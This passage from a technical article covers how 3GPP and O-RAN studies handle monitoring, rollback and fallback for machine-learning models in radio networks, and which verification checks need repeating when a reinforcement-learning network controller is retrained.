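3GPP's studies explore possible provisions and are not binding. 3GPP's *AI/ML management* describes a study that covered more than 40 use cases, including conditions for retraining. 3GPP's draft study *TR 28.858* (2024) already had a section on exploration in reinforcement learning. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), a research proposal that builds on another 3GPP study, separates quick responses from slow ones. When short-term performance falls too low, a controller near the radio can keep the model,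 switch it off, choose another available model or use a conventional procedure. Retraining happens elsewhere and takes longer.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE similarly divides its work between working groups, which write specifications, and a research group, which publishes studies. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) gives an example of how the alliance's interfaces support monitoring. A model determines how many antennas a base station can turn off to save energy. A slower controller sends the resulting limits to a faster one, which picks a setting within them. Energy and service measurements return over a separate interface, and the operator uses them to judge whether the model needs an update. If the equipment comes from several suppliers, the operator also has to verify which version of the model is running after an update or rollback.

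Less is settled about the fastest decisions, which would be made inside the radio node. The O-RAN research group has studied that design, and the paper suggests that laboratory tests could help a working group define the design's deadlines and fallback behaviour.

Some designs for O-RAN go further than the 3GPP requirements. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that checks a retrained model's licence, explainability and test coverage before signing and distributing it. Applications can also return to a fixed earlier version. This is a research architecture that an operator could build, but O-RAN does not require it.

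### Retraining a policy in service

Retraining can restore performance after a real change, but it replaces the policy that engineers tested and explained with one that they haven't. The new version can also lose behaviour that worked well, as Sage did when Hè and colleagues fine-tuned it. Most of the earlier checks therefore need repeating:

| Earlier check | How retraining affects it | What to repeat |
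|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | They apply to one set of weights | Every verification question |
| Decision trees and concept explanations | They describe the old policy's choices | Recording the new policy's actions and refitting |
| Worst-case search | New weights can have new weaknesses | The search, plus a replay of all known failures |
| Run-time correction rules | They correct the old policy's mistakes | A test of whether each rule still helps |
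| Value-disagreement monitor | It estimates rewards under the old policy | Training of the value networks and their thresholds |
| Novelty detector | It may still flag conditions that the new policy has learned | Fitting to the new training data |
| Drift reference | It records the old policy's behaviour | A new reference period |
| Live comparison | It measured the old policy | A limited trial |

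Retraining doesn't change a hand-written fallback rule, so earlier tests of the fallback on its own remain valid. But engineers should test the handover again, because the new policy may leave the network in different states when the fallback takes over.

The computer checks take hours for a controller like Pensieve, which is practical if retraining is occasional. The live trial is the main constraint, because on a site of Puffer's size, a policy retrained every day would be replaced long before its trial could give a clear result. Daily retraining also brought Fugu no measurable benefit there, so a fixed daily schedule can leave an operator without clear trial results and with no improvement in performance.

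The choice of retraining data also needs care after an alarm. If a fallback has been running the network, the newest logs record its actions, not the learned policy's. They show the new conditions but may include few of the states that the learned policy would lead the network into. Training only on recent data could also weaken the policy in older conditions that are likely to return, such as winter traffic. Ameur and colleagues' plan to mix old and new data is sensible for this reason. However, they also plan to return the agent to service automatically, which would leave no time for a trial unless the operator added one.

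Keeping the previous version available protects an operator against a bad update. It protects less against drift, because the previous version's performance was already falling. If the new policy fails its trial and the old one no longer suits the network, the hand-written rule may have to run for weeks, so the operator needs to know how well it performs in everyday use as well as in emergencies.
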